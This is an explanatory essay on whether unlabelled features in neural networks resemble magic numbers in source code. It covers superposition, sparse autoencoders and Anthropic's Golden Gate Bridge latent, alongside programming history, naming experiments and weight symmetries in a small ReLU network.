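# Are Unnamed Features in Neural Networks Like Magic Numbers in Code?

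## Magic numbers in code and features in neural networks

In programming, a magic number is a value written directly into source code without an explanation of what it means. Programmers have long considered this bad style. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody wrote explanations for those either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, and they usually record what they find by giving it a name in ordinary language. This looks much like what a programmer does when tidying up someone else's code.

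Here is a line of the sort that programmers object to:

`total = price * 1.05`

The total is five per cent higher than the price. The extra could be a sales tax, a service charge or the shop's own markup, so a programmer who has to update the tax rate cannot tell whether to change this line.

And here is an item from inside a language model:

`34M/31164353`

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network on the internal numbers of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. This produced a table of about 34 million entries, and the long number is the position of one of them. The researchers looked at the passages of text that activated this entry most strongly, found the same landmark in nearly all of them, and labelled the entry "Golden Gate Bridge".

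Somebody typed the magic number 1.05 and presumably knew why, but the unlabelled entry came out of training. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Still, the person reading the code and the person reading the table are in much the same position, since each is looking at a number that has some effect and wants to know what it is for.

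### Literals, named constants and enumerated types

A **magic number** is a literal value in source code whose meaning the code does not state, like the 1.05 in `total = price * 1.05`. A literal is a value written directly in the code. According to *DCL06-C. Use meaningful symbolic constants to represent literal values*, a coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, programmers call literals magic numbers "because their purpose is often obscured". LLVM's *readability-magic-numbers*, an automatic check for C++ code, uses a cruder test because a program cannot judge what a reader will understand: it flags whole numbers and decimals that are not replaced by a constant or symbol. The definition based on meaning is the one that matters for the comparison with neural networks.

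Some magic numbers are arbitrary choices, such as the size chosen for a block of memory. Others stand for what CMU SEI calls a "malleable concept", such as the age of adulthood, which differs from country to country. A sales tax rate is another example.

A **named constant** is a fixed value that code refers to by a descriptive name, declared in one place:

`SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER = 1.05`

The earlier line then becomes `total = price * SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER`. The program computes the same total, but the code is easier to understand. The name helps only if it adds information about what the number means. Writing `SIXTEEN = 16` technically follows the rule but adds no such information.

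An **enumerated type** is a closed list of named, mutually exclusive values:

`enum CardSuit { CLUBS, DIAMONDS, HEARTS, SPADES };`

The computer stores the names as ordinary integers, here 0 to 3, and a programmer rarely needs to know which suit has which number. A card has exactly one suit, and adding a fifth suit requires editing the declaration. O'Reilly's *Avoid magic numbers*, an extract from a book of C++ coding standards, recommends using both named constants and enumerated types in place of bare numbers. It also warns, "One 42 may not be the same as another 42." The same digits can mean different things in different parts of a program.

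### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors and adds up the products. These factors, called **weights**, are fixed by training and set how strongly one part of the network affects another. The result is an **activation**, a number (or list of numbers) that the network computes while processing a particular input. If a unit has the weights 0.5 and −1 and receives the numbers 6 and 1, it adds 3 and −1 to get an activation of 2. If it receives 1 and 6 instead, the same weights give a sum of −5.5. Many networks would turn that into an activation of 0, because they apply a function called ReLU that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

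A language model does this for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each layer it holds a list of activations for that token, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A **neuron** is a single entry in such a list, at a place where the network applies a function like ReLU to each entry separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for that case. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information along through a running total called the residual stream, and no function there singles out individual entries. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation, and the model would behave the same with completely different entries, so there is little reason to expect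 any one entry of the residual stream to mean something by itself.

A **feature** is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation extends in that direction. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". To read a feature off an activation, one multiplies the activation vector and the feature's direction vector entry by entry and adds the products. If both vectors have length 1, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

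The word "feature" has never had a settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a single neuron, a direction, a component of a circuit (the part of a network that produces some behaviour), and the dominant one, an entry in the kind of table that Anthropic's researchers built. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. They also treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Sharkey and colleagues note that, because of this confusion, many researchers call the table entry a latent. "Feature"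 can then refer to whatever the network itself represents, and whether a given latent matches any feature remains an open question.

### Three features in two dimensions

A few neurons each stand for one feature, such as those in image-recognition networks that respond to curves and little else. Far more are **polysemantic**, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so the label "cat face" would be wrong whenever the neuron responds to a car. The researchers also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server).

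One explanation is **superposition**, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. Two features could sit at right angles and leave each other alone, but a third has to lean on at least one of them. For three equally important and equally rare features, Elhage and colleagues point out, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart:

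$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. When A is present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and reading off the three features gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, although neither B nor C is there at all. This false reading is called interference. ReLU removes it as long as one feature is present at a time, because the false readings are negative. With more than one feature present, it cannot put things right:

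| Features present | Raw readings of A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B occur together, each reads at half its true strength. When all three occur, the arrows cancel and the layer represents none of them. So the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, exactly one is present in about 13.5 per cent and two or more in about 0.7 per cent, so the interference is rare enough to be worth accepting for a third feature.

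Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When five features of unequal importance were always present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features in overlapping directions.

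The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the layer's two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes, the horizontal neuron takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, while the vertical neuron takes 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Each neuron therefore responds to more than one feature.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four possible situations, each followed by a different word that the model has to predict. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the error falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models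 as a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features do lie in overlapping directions, looking at neurons one by one will not find them. The most common tool for the job is the **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set it out in two equations. An encoder takes an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and turns it into a longer list $f$ of $m$ numbers:

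$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original from that longer list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The two $W$s are tables of weights, the two $b$s are lists of fixed offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that leaves no negative numbers and many zeros. Each of the $m$ positions in $f$ is a **latent**. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction, and the number in that position of $f$ is the amount of that direction to put into the sum. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

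$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty that grows with the amount of activity in $f$; in a common version, $S(f)$ is the sum of the entries of $f$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$. A larger value leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate.

The triangle shows why the penalty is there. If an SAE has the directions A, B and C as its dictionary, it can reconstruct the activation (1, 0) with one copy of A. Because A, B and C add up to zero, two copies of A plus one each of B and C work equally well, as do three copies of A plus two each of B and C. The first term of the loss is zero in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The penalties are 1, 4 and 7 respectively, so the full loss favors A alone. Whether that recovers what the network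 "really" represents depends on the assumption that real features are rare in the same way.

Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents; the "34M" in the Golden Gate entry refers to the largest. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the copies accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the original activations, so up to 35 per cent was missing. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

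This training doesn't name the latents. The training data are activations and the loss compares numbers with numbers, so no words enter the process. The result is a numbered list of directions, and the numbering is arbitrary. If the latents were shuffled along with their weights and offsets, the SAE would make the same copies with the same loss, so the Golden Gate latent could just as well have been number 7.

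People, or other language models working for them, name the latents afterwards. Leask and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to collect the texts on which a latent is active and see what they have in common. The texts that most strongly activated latent 31164353 were easy to interpret. One passage was about trying to reach the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, another was about guarding it, and another compared a different bridge to it. Templeton and colleagues found that other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments activated the latent more weakly. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. In each of the other languages they tried, it was the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. When they forced its activation far above its normal range, the model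 began to describe itself as the bridge. This is a very good label by the standards of latents, and the researchers chose the example because it was straightforward.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose somebody argues that an unnamed feature is a fault of the same kind as the 1.05 in the shop's code, and that researchers should therefore find it and name it as a programmer would. The argument needs four premises, all of them true of the 1.05 if it is the tax rate:

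1. The number stands for something definite.
2. People can separate it from the rest of the system and put it on a list.
3. A short name can convey correctly what it stands for.
4. Having the name helps people to check the system and to change it.

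## Why programmers object to unexplained numbers

Programmers have made this argument about source code for about half a century, possibly longer. In *Clean Code* (2008), a popular guide to programming style, Robert Martin recalls reading the rule against magic numbers in the late 1960s, in introductory manuals for the early programming languages COBOL, FORTRAN and PL/1.

### From the COBOL manuals to the coding standards

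IBM was more relaxed about it in 1961. The example of a constant in IBM's *Common Business Oriented Language (COBOL) General Information* (1961) is a ten per cent tax on certain goods. Since the rate never varied, the writers reasoned, it would be convenient to put it straight into the program:

`COMPUTE TAX = .10 * PRICE`

They then gave an alternative, defining the name TAX-PERCENT in another part of the program and writing it in place of .10, a tax rate that could change. They said the two statements have "precisely the same meaning" and the programmer was free to choose either.

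COBOL's designers don't seem to have cared much about named constants either. The 1961 language had a special section for them, but the designers later deleted it, according to Honeywell's *Level 66 COBOL Reference Manual* (1977). Honeywell's own version still accepted the section.

A much-repeated line about FORTRAN, possibly a joke, is that giving pi a name "simplifies modifying the program, should the value of pi change". WIST (2011), a collection of quotations, attributes it to a manual for Xerox computers. Pi will not change, but naming it is still good advice because a programmer may want more or fewer digits, and one copy of 3.141592653589793 is easier to check for typing errors than thirty.

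The objection appears in its modern form in Kernighan and Ritchie's textbook *The C Programming Language* (1978), whose section *Symbolic Constants* calls it "bad practice to bury 'magic numbers' like 300 and 20 in a program". In the book's program for printing a table of Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures, 300 was the highest temperature and 20 was the step from one row to the next. Kernighan and Ritchie objected that such numbers give later readers little information and are hard to change systematically. They named the two numbers `UPPER` and `STEP` instead.

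Kernighan had also written *The Elements of Programming Style* with P. J. Plauger, and many programmers followed its advice on meaningful names. Rob Pike thought some of them took it too literally. In *Notes on Programming in C* (1989), he praised the book but said that length does not make a name better, and he preferred `maxval` to `MaximumValueUntilOverflow`.

By the 1990s the advice had become numbered rules. Rule 37 in *Constants*, a chapter of Henricson and Nyquist's C++ rules (1992), is to avoid numeric values in code and use symbolic ones. The advice continued in Sutter and Alexandrescu's C++ coding standards and the C rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), both mentioned earlier. In its risk assessment, though, SEI rates the severity of breaking the rule as low and harm as "unlikely".

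### The argument with a pack of cards

Here is a program that shuffles a pack of cards. The function `randomInt(x)` picks a random whole number from 1 to x.

```
for i from 1 to 52
    j := i + randomInt(53 - i) - 1
    swap cards i and j
```

On the first pass the program swaps card 1 with a random card from the whole pack. On the second it swaps card 2 with a random card from position 2 onwards, and so on to the end.

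Suppose somebody wants to shuffle a tarot pack, which has 78 cards, and replaces every 52 in the program with 78 but leaves the 53 unchanged. Then j can never be higher than 52, so the first 52 passes shuffle only the first 52 cards and leave the other 26 in place. On pass 53 the program calls `randomInt` for a number between 1 and 0, which is impossible. Depending on how `randomInt` handles this, the program may crash, or it may carry on and produce a badly shuffled pack.

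The replacement can also cause errors elsewhere. If another part of the program divides a yearly subscription by 52 to get a weekly price, it now divides by 78, as if a year had 78 weeks. And if the programmer used a plain text search, the part number 1523 becomes 1783.

All four premises hold for this program, though some of them need a little care.

**The number stands for something definite.** The 52 in the loop is the number of cards, and the 52 in the subscription is the number of weeks in a year. A reader may not know which is which, but there is a right answer, because the programmer had one in mind and the program uses the numbers accordingly. The 53 is one more than the number of cards and doesn't count anything itself, so nobody can explain it without mentioning the 52. Sutter and Alexandrescu, in the extract published by O'Reilly, describe a similar case, an 84 that a programmer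 got by doubling a 42 that appeared five lines earlier.

**People can separate it from the rest and put it on a list.** The programmer can move the values to the top of the file, and the program will do exactly what it did before:

```
deckSize := 52
weeksPerYear := 52
```

The 53 becomes `deckSize + 1`, so the code now shows a connection that used to exist only in the programmer's head. A tool can find all the literals, but it cannot determine which belong together. For this reason, SourceMaking's *Replace Magic Number with Symbolic Constant* instructs programmers to check each occurrence of a number before replacing it.

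A short name such as `deckSize` can correctly convey what a number stands for, but the computer does not check that it does. Most compilers, the programs that translate source code for the machine, will reject `dekSize` because nobody has declared a constant of that name, but they would accept `weeksPerYear` as the declared name for the number of cards. The program would shuffle just as well, but the name could mislead anyone who read it.

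**The name helps people check and change the system.** For the tarot pack, the programmer now edits one line. In some programs, failing to update every copy of a number is a security problem. SEI gives the example of a program that reserves 256 bytes of memory and then reads up to 256 bytes of input into it. If somebody reduces the first number but forgets the second, a long input will overwrite whatever is stored just after the reserved memory.

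The last premise covers two benefits that a named constant usually provides together. The name explains the number to the reader, and programmers can change the value in one place. Either benefit is possible without the other. A comment beside each 52 would explain the number but leave several copies to edit. Replacing those copies with a constant called `N1` would leave only one to edit, but wouldn't explain what the number means.

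Naming a number has the drawback of hiding its value. Somebody who wants to know how many times the loop runs has to look up `deckSize`, which in a large program may be declared in another file. *Not-Always-Best Practices* (2016) argues on these grounds that naming a constant can do more harm than good. The drawback is trivial in the shuffling program, but it is a reason not to name every number.

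### Numbers that need no name

Programmers don't want to name every number. Most guides let them leave unnamed the 0 and 1 used as the starting value and step of a loop, the 2 in a test for even numbers, and the 1,000 that converts kilograms to grams. The usual example from geometry is the 2 in the circumference of a circle, 2πr, since writing `TWO * PI * radius` would add no information.

SEI makes an explicit exception for numbers that "are themselves the abstraction you want to represent", and illustrates it with the formula for solving quadratic equations:

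`x = (-b + sqrt(b*b - 4*a*c)) / (2*a);`

Replacing the digits with `FOUR` and `TWO` makes the line harder to read. The 4 comes from the algebra used to derive the formula, which a name of a few words can't explain. Only readers who don't know the formula need that explanation, and they would need a textbook for it. The 4 will also never change, so naming it wouldn't make the code easier to update.

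In *Magic Numbers are Bad*, Sweigart mocks the overuse of named constants with a list that includes `ONE = 1` and `TWO = 99999999`. Like `SIXTEEN = 16`, the first is useless because its name only repeats its value. The second would mislead anyone who assumed that `TWO` meant 2.

A handy test is to ask what the best name for a number would be. If the best name is just the number read aloud, it does not need one. The answer depends on the use and not on the digit, as a Usenet exchange from 1990 illustrates. Somebody had recalled a suggestion that programming languages should require a name for every constant except zero and one. Hascall, in *Language principles*, replied with the line `average = (a + b) / TWO` and joked that people who write such things should be beaten. He then offered a better version:

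`average = (a + b) / N_TERMS`

This 2 is the number of terms in the sum, so it has to become 3 if somebody adds a third term, c. The 2 in 2πr stays the same however the program changes. Some automatic checkers allow all 2s, so they treat the two cases alike.

Text can create the same problem, though numbers are the most common cause. SEI objects to a line of code that contains the port number 1234 and the text "localhost", the name of the computer to connect to, because both are hard to change there.

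### A tax rate, an order code and 0x5f3759df

Magic numbers differ in what it takes to explain them.

A tax rate is **a quantity with a reason**, because it measures something outside the program. Once a reader knows from its name that the multiplier 1.05 is meant to be the sales tax, he or she can look up the law and see whether it is right. The number of cards in a pack is another example.

Other unexplained numbers are **arbitrary codes**. In a shop's program, the line `if order.status == 3` might check whether an order has been shipped. The programmer could have used 7 instead, provided that the rest of the program did too. IBM's 1961 COBOL manual gives the example of a wholesaler of rubber door mats who records red mats as 1, green as 2, blue as 3 and black as 4. A programmer could define names for these codes and write `IF RED`, which IBM described as exactly equivalent to `IF COLOR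 = 1`. Nothing about the number 1 reveals that it means red, so a reader without the name would have to find the list of codes or watch which mats went out with a 1 on the card. Arithmetic on such codes is meaningless, since red plus green does not make blue even though 1 plus 2 makes 3. A name explains this kind of number almost completely, because there is nothing else to know about it.

The most famous magic number of all is neither of these. It is **a tuned value whose reason nobody wrote down**, and it appears in a function that computes one divided by the square root of x. Video games need this calculation constantly, for example to scale an arrow to length 1. Lomont, in *Fast Inverse Square Root* (2003), describes coming across the function on a forum for game programmers. Its central line is

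`i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);`

The constant is 1,597,463,007 written in base 16. Rose-Hulman's *Fast Inverse Square Root* reproduces the version from the game Quake III, which has the comment "what the fuck?" beside this line.

The explanation starts with the way computers store fractions. They write a positive number as $x = 2^e(1+m)$, with $m$ between 0 and 1, and pack $e$ and $m$ into 32 bits. If one reads the same bits as a whole number, the result is

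$$I_x = 2^{23}\,(e + 127 + m)$$

The exact logarithm of $x$ to base 2 is $e + \log_2(1+m)$. For $m$ between 0 and 1, $\log_2(1+m)$ is never more than about 0.086 above $m$, so one can replace it with $m + \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a small correction. This gives

$$I_x \approx 2^{23}\,(\log_2 x + 127 - \sigma)$$

In other words, the misread bits are a rough logarithm, stretched and shifted. The logarithm of $1/\sqrt{x}$ is minus one half of the logarithm of $x$. Putting that into the formula gives the whole number that belongs to the answer $y$:

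$$I_y \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 2^{23}\,(127 - \sigma) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,I_x$$

This is the mysterious line. The expression `i >> 1` halves the integer `i`, and the term in front of it is the constant, which equals 0x5f3759df when $\sigma$ = 0.0450465.

The correct answer for x = 4 is 0.5. The line produces about 0.483, which is 3.4 per cent too low. The function then applies one round of Newton's method, a standard way of improving a guess, and gets 0.4992.

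So mathematics explains why a number of about this size works, but not why the programmer chose exactly this one. Divided by $2^{23}$, the constant is 190.43243. Any sensible $\sigma$ gives a figure between about 190.37 and 190.5, so the whole-number part is always 190, but the decimals depend on which errors one most wants to avoid. Rose-Hulman reports that nobody knows how the original programmer arrived at them. Lomont came close to the original constant by looking for the value that minimizes the largest error. The best constant he found by testing, 0x5f375a86, is slightly better than the original, reducing the largest error after one round of Newton's method from 0.175228 to 0.175124 per cent.

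A descriptive name such as `INVERSE_SQRT_START` would not have helped much here, because readers could already see that the constant gave the starting guess for an inverse square root. They wanted the derivation, which takes a paragraph to explain. The reason for a number can also mean either why it works or why somebody picked it. Analysis recovered most of why this constant works decades after the trick came into use, but the reason somebody picked it is probably lost.

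### Experiments on names

Two controlled experiments give a rough idea of how much good names help. Both changed variable names but left numeric constants alone, so they are indirect evidence about magic numbers.

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt recruited 72 professional C# programmers online for *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*. Each programmer looked for mistakes in three 15-line functions. One function used whole words as names, such as `customer`, another used three-letter abbreviations, such as `cus`, and the third used single letters. A typical mistake was a line that added the right item to the wrong list. The programmers found 0.78 mistakes per minute with words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, so they were about 20 per cent faster with words. The median search took 85 seconds with words and 100 with letters.

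This effect is real but small (dz = 0.32, so the average advantage was about a third of the standard deviation of that advantage across people). Abbreviations were no better than single letters, even though `cus` looks like a decent hint. A name seems to help only if it is readable at once, at least in a short function.

A smaller experiment ended up testing the effect of bad names, although its designers had not planned to. In 2017, Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, gave nine professional programmers six methods (short named pieces of a program) from widely used Java libraries and asked what each one did. They removed the methods' names. For each method, some participants saw the original variable names from the start. The others began with a, b, c and so on, and the experimenter revealed the real names in two steps, after at most ten minutes each.

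| Method | Minutes, original names | Minutes, letters at first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | Names significantly faster |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | Names significantly faster |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 | Names significantly faster |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | No significant difference |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | Two of four wrong with names; no test run |
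| `abbreviateMiddle` | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups | With names, one gave up and one was wrong |

Good names made a large difference. In `reverse`, which reverses the order of part of a list, the code subtracts 1 from the end position because that position is excluded. All six participants who started with letters as names overlooked the significance of that −1 until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`. The −1 is the same kind of detail as the 53 in the shuffling program.

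The other three methods had poor names. `abbreviateMiddle` contains a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string", though it holds a length. In `replaceChars`, the names led people to think that the method replaced one piece of text with another, when it actually replaces individual characters. Three of the four participants who had the names from the start made this assumption within minutes, and two never gave it up. Everyone who started with letters instead of names got it right.

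Avidan and Feitelson conclude that people did better on the badly named methods without the names. This slightly overstates the result, because the participants who started with letters saw some or all of the names before they finished, and they may have done better because they had to read the code first. Still, a plausible wrong name can evidently be worse, for a while, than no name, which is worth remembering when researchers label latents.

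These results come from very few participants, all of them men at one company, with no more than nine in any comparison in the table. The methods dealt only with lists and text. Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen any of the methods for their bad names, and did not realise how bad the names were until the experiment was under way. Six methods are too few to estimate how common bad names are, but finding them in three of the six suggests that they are not rare, even in popular code that many programmers have read.

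One reason may be that people do not agree on names. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people to choose words for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.2. This is a serious problem for somebody who has to guess which word a computer will accept. It matters less to a reader of code, who only has to understand the chosen name, so `numberOfCards` would do as well as `deckSize`. When Avidan and Feitelson asked their participants to name the methods, nobody suggested `indexOfAny`. One suggested `indexOfFirstOccurrence`, which is just as accurate, but a programmer who searched the library for that name would not find the method.

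## Which numbers in a neural network resemble a magic number

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made an early version of the objection against neural networks in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He wrote that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients, its weights, is "not accessible outside that net". He called this the "Problem of Opacity" and thought it the most serious of the limitations he discussed.

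Minsky's complaint goes further than the programmers'. An unexplained 1.05 in code is a problem only for people, since the computer can multiply by it without an explanation. Minsky thought that opaque numbers would also hold back the machine. In his view, if one part of a mind stores what it knows in thousands of small weights, another part cannot extract a piece of that knowledge and reuse it, and it is hard to tell which piece is responsible when the whole system works. He therefore expected such networks to stop improving at some size, though he allowed that this size might be large enough for most purposes. Judging by today's language models, any such limit is very large.

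Minsky wrote that we cannot always avoid opaque systems and should not always try, because people often have to decide by adding up evidence, and analysing every decision "wouldn't pay" even if they could do it. He suspected that brains have the same problem and get round it by having some parts build rough models of what other parts do.

He also did not think that symbols guarantee clarity. One of his examples is a condition on four statements: AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD. The line contains no unexplained numbers, and every letter may have a clear meaning, but it still needs explaining because it takes a moment to see that it means "at least two of the four are true".

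### Programs without source code

A trained network is perhaps less like badly written source code than like a program whose source code is missing. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a long string of machine instructions with no comments and usually no names. Someone who has only the binary has to reverse engineer it, that is, work out from the instructions what the program does. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, made the comparison in detail in 2022. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matches the parts as follows:

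| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights and offsets |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Magic numbers have no row. A feature corresponds to a variable, whose value changes from one input to the next, whereas a magic number such as 1.05 is constant. So labelling a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" is more like renaming the variable `x` to `customer` than like naming a tax rate. The experiments on variable names may therefore be more relevant to feature labels than to magic numbers.

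In 2020 Olah had used a different piece of code to make a related point. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, showed a slide that begins:

```
is_line = ???
is_curve = ???
is_dog = ???
```

The slide reverses the magic number problem in `total = price * 1.05`, where the reader can see the number but has no name for it. The slide gives the names but not their definitions. Somebody who has labelled every neuron in a network without studying the weights has the same problem as the slide's reader.

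Olah planned to understand the neurons first and then the weights that connect them, because a weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects detect. His team concluded that a neuron with the index 4b:409 in the image model Inception v1 detected dog heads. They used a picture generated to excite the neuron as its "variable name", since the picture was easier to remember than the index. Olah (2023) stressed in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that such pictures are only names, and that the weights correspond to an assignment such as `i = 1`. A car detector in the same model has weights that make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and these weights are roughly what belongs on the right of `is_car = ???`.

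His team also tested their understanding of some of these definitions. Without copying the trained values, they wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to curve detectors.

Before any of this, a reverse engineer has to decide where one variable ends and the next begins. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose two neighbouring bytes contain 1 and 44. They could be two small numbers or a single larger one, 1 × 256 + 44 = 300. The bytes look the same in both cases, so the engineer has to find the instructions that use them to tell which it is. The 1.05 in the shop's code does not have this problem, because anyone can see which characters belong to the number.

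Olah points out that computer processors work on whole bytes, which encourages tidy layouts and makes the job easier. Functions like ReLU have a similar effect in networks because they act on each neuron separately, which often encourages a feature to line up with a neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, so the boundaries between neurons often don't match the boundaries between features.

### A network with two hidden units

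Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

$$y = 3\cdot\text{relu}(2x) - \text{relu}(x - 4)$$

The network has one input, x, one output, y, and two neurons in between, called hidden units. When x is 5, the hidden units' activations are 10 and 1, and the output is 3 × 10 − 1 = 29.

Suppose a cheese shop charges £6 a kilo for the first four kilos and £5 a kilo after that, so five kilos cost £24 + £5 = £29. A network trained on the shop's receipts could learn a formula that gives the right price for any weight of cheese. The 4 could be recognisable in that formula even though neither the 6 nor the 5 appears in it.

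**Swapping the units** changes nothing:

$$y = -\text{relu}(x - 4) + 3\cdot\text{relu}(2x)$$

The first unit is now the second, and five kilos still cost £29. Everything that belongs to a unit has to move with it. If the units swapped only their outgoing weights, the output would be 3 × 1 − 10 = −7 instead of 29. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other changes that don't affect a network's function. The units in a hidden layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits. So a unit's index is an arbitrary code, like the 3 for a shipped order in the shop's program.

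Changing the 3 to a 4 raises the output from 29 to 39. The shop now charges £8 a kilo, falling to £7. A weight is like the 1.05 in that it is a value the result depends on.

**Rescaling a unit** makes things awkward. One can multiply its incoming weight by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten:

$$y = 0.3\cdot\text{relu}(20x) - \text{relu}(x - 4)$$

At x = 5 the first unit's activation is now 100 instead of 10, but 0.3 × 100 is still 30, so the output is still 29. This works for every x, because multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It fails for negative numbers. For example, −3·relu(−2x) is 0 at x = 5. The outgoing weight could therefore be 3, 0.3 or a million without changing the output, if the incoming weight is scaled to match.

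So the argument's first premise, that the number stands for something definite, is false of the 3 alone. It does hold for the product of the two weights, 3 × 2 = 6, which is the price per kilo and stays the same however one rescales the unit.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, state the general rule that if a quantity changes while the function stays exactly the same, it belongs to one way of writing the network down rather than to the function the network learned. They show that a standard method of estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are can give different answers for two rescaled copies of one network, even though the copies make identical predictions.

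They fix this by converting every network to a standard version before applying the method. One such version balances the incoming and outgoing weights, which would turn the first unit of the cheese network into √6·relu(√6·x), with both weights at about 2.45. The weight then has a definite value, but only because someone chose a rule for setting it.

Researchers often train with weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. This would favour the balanced version, because the squares of its two weights add up to 12, compared with 13 for the original weights and 400.09 for 0.3 and 20. That would explain the 2.45, but the explanation concerns training, not cheese. Source code can be rewritten in the same way, since `price * 2.1 * 0.5` gives the same total as `price * 1.05`, but a programmer with the tax rate in mind would never write it that way.

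**Rotating** goes further than rescaling, because it mixes the entries of a list with each other. Transformers allow it in attention, where one token draws on information from others. To set how much one token draws on another, the model computes a list of numbers for each, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score. For (1, 2) and (3, 1) the score is 3 + 2 = 5. After a quarter turn the lists are (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), so every entry is different, but the score is still 2 + 3 = 5. One can build the turn into the weights that produce the lists.

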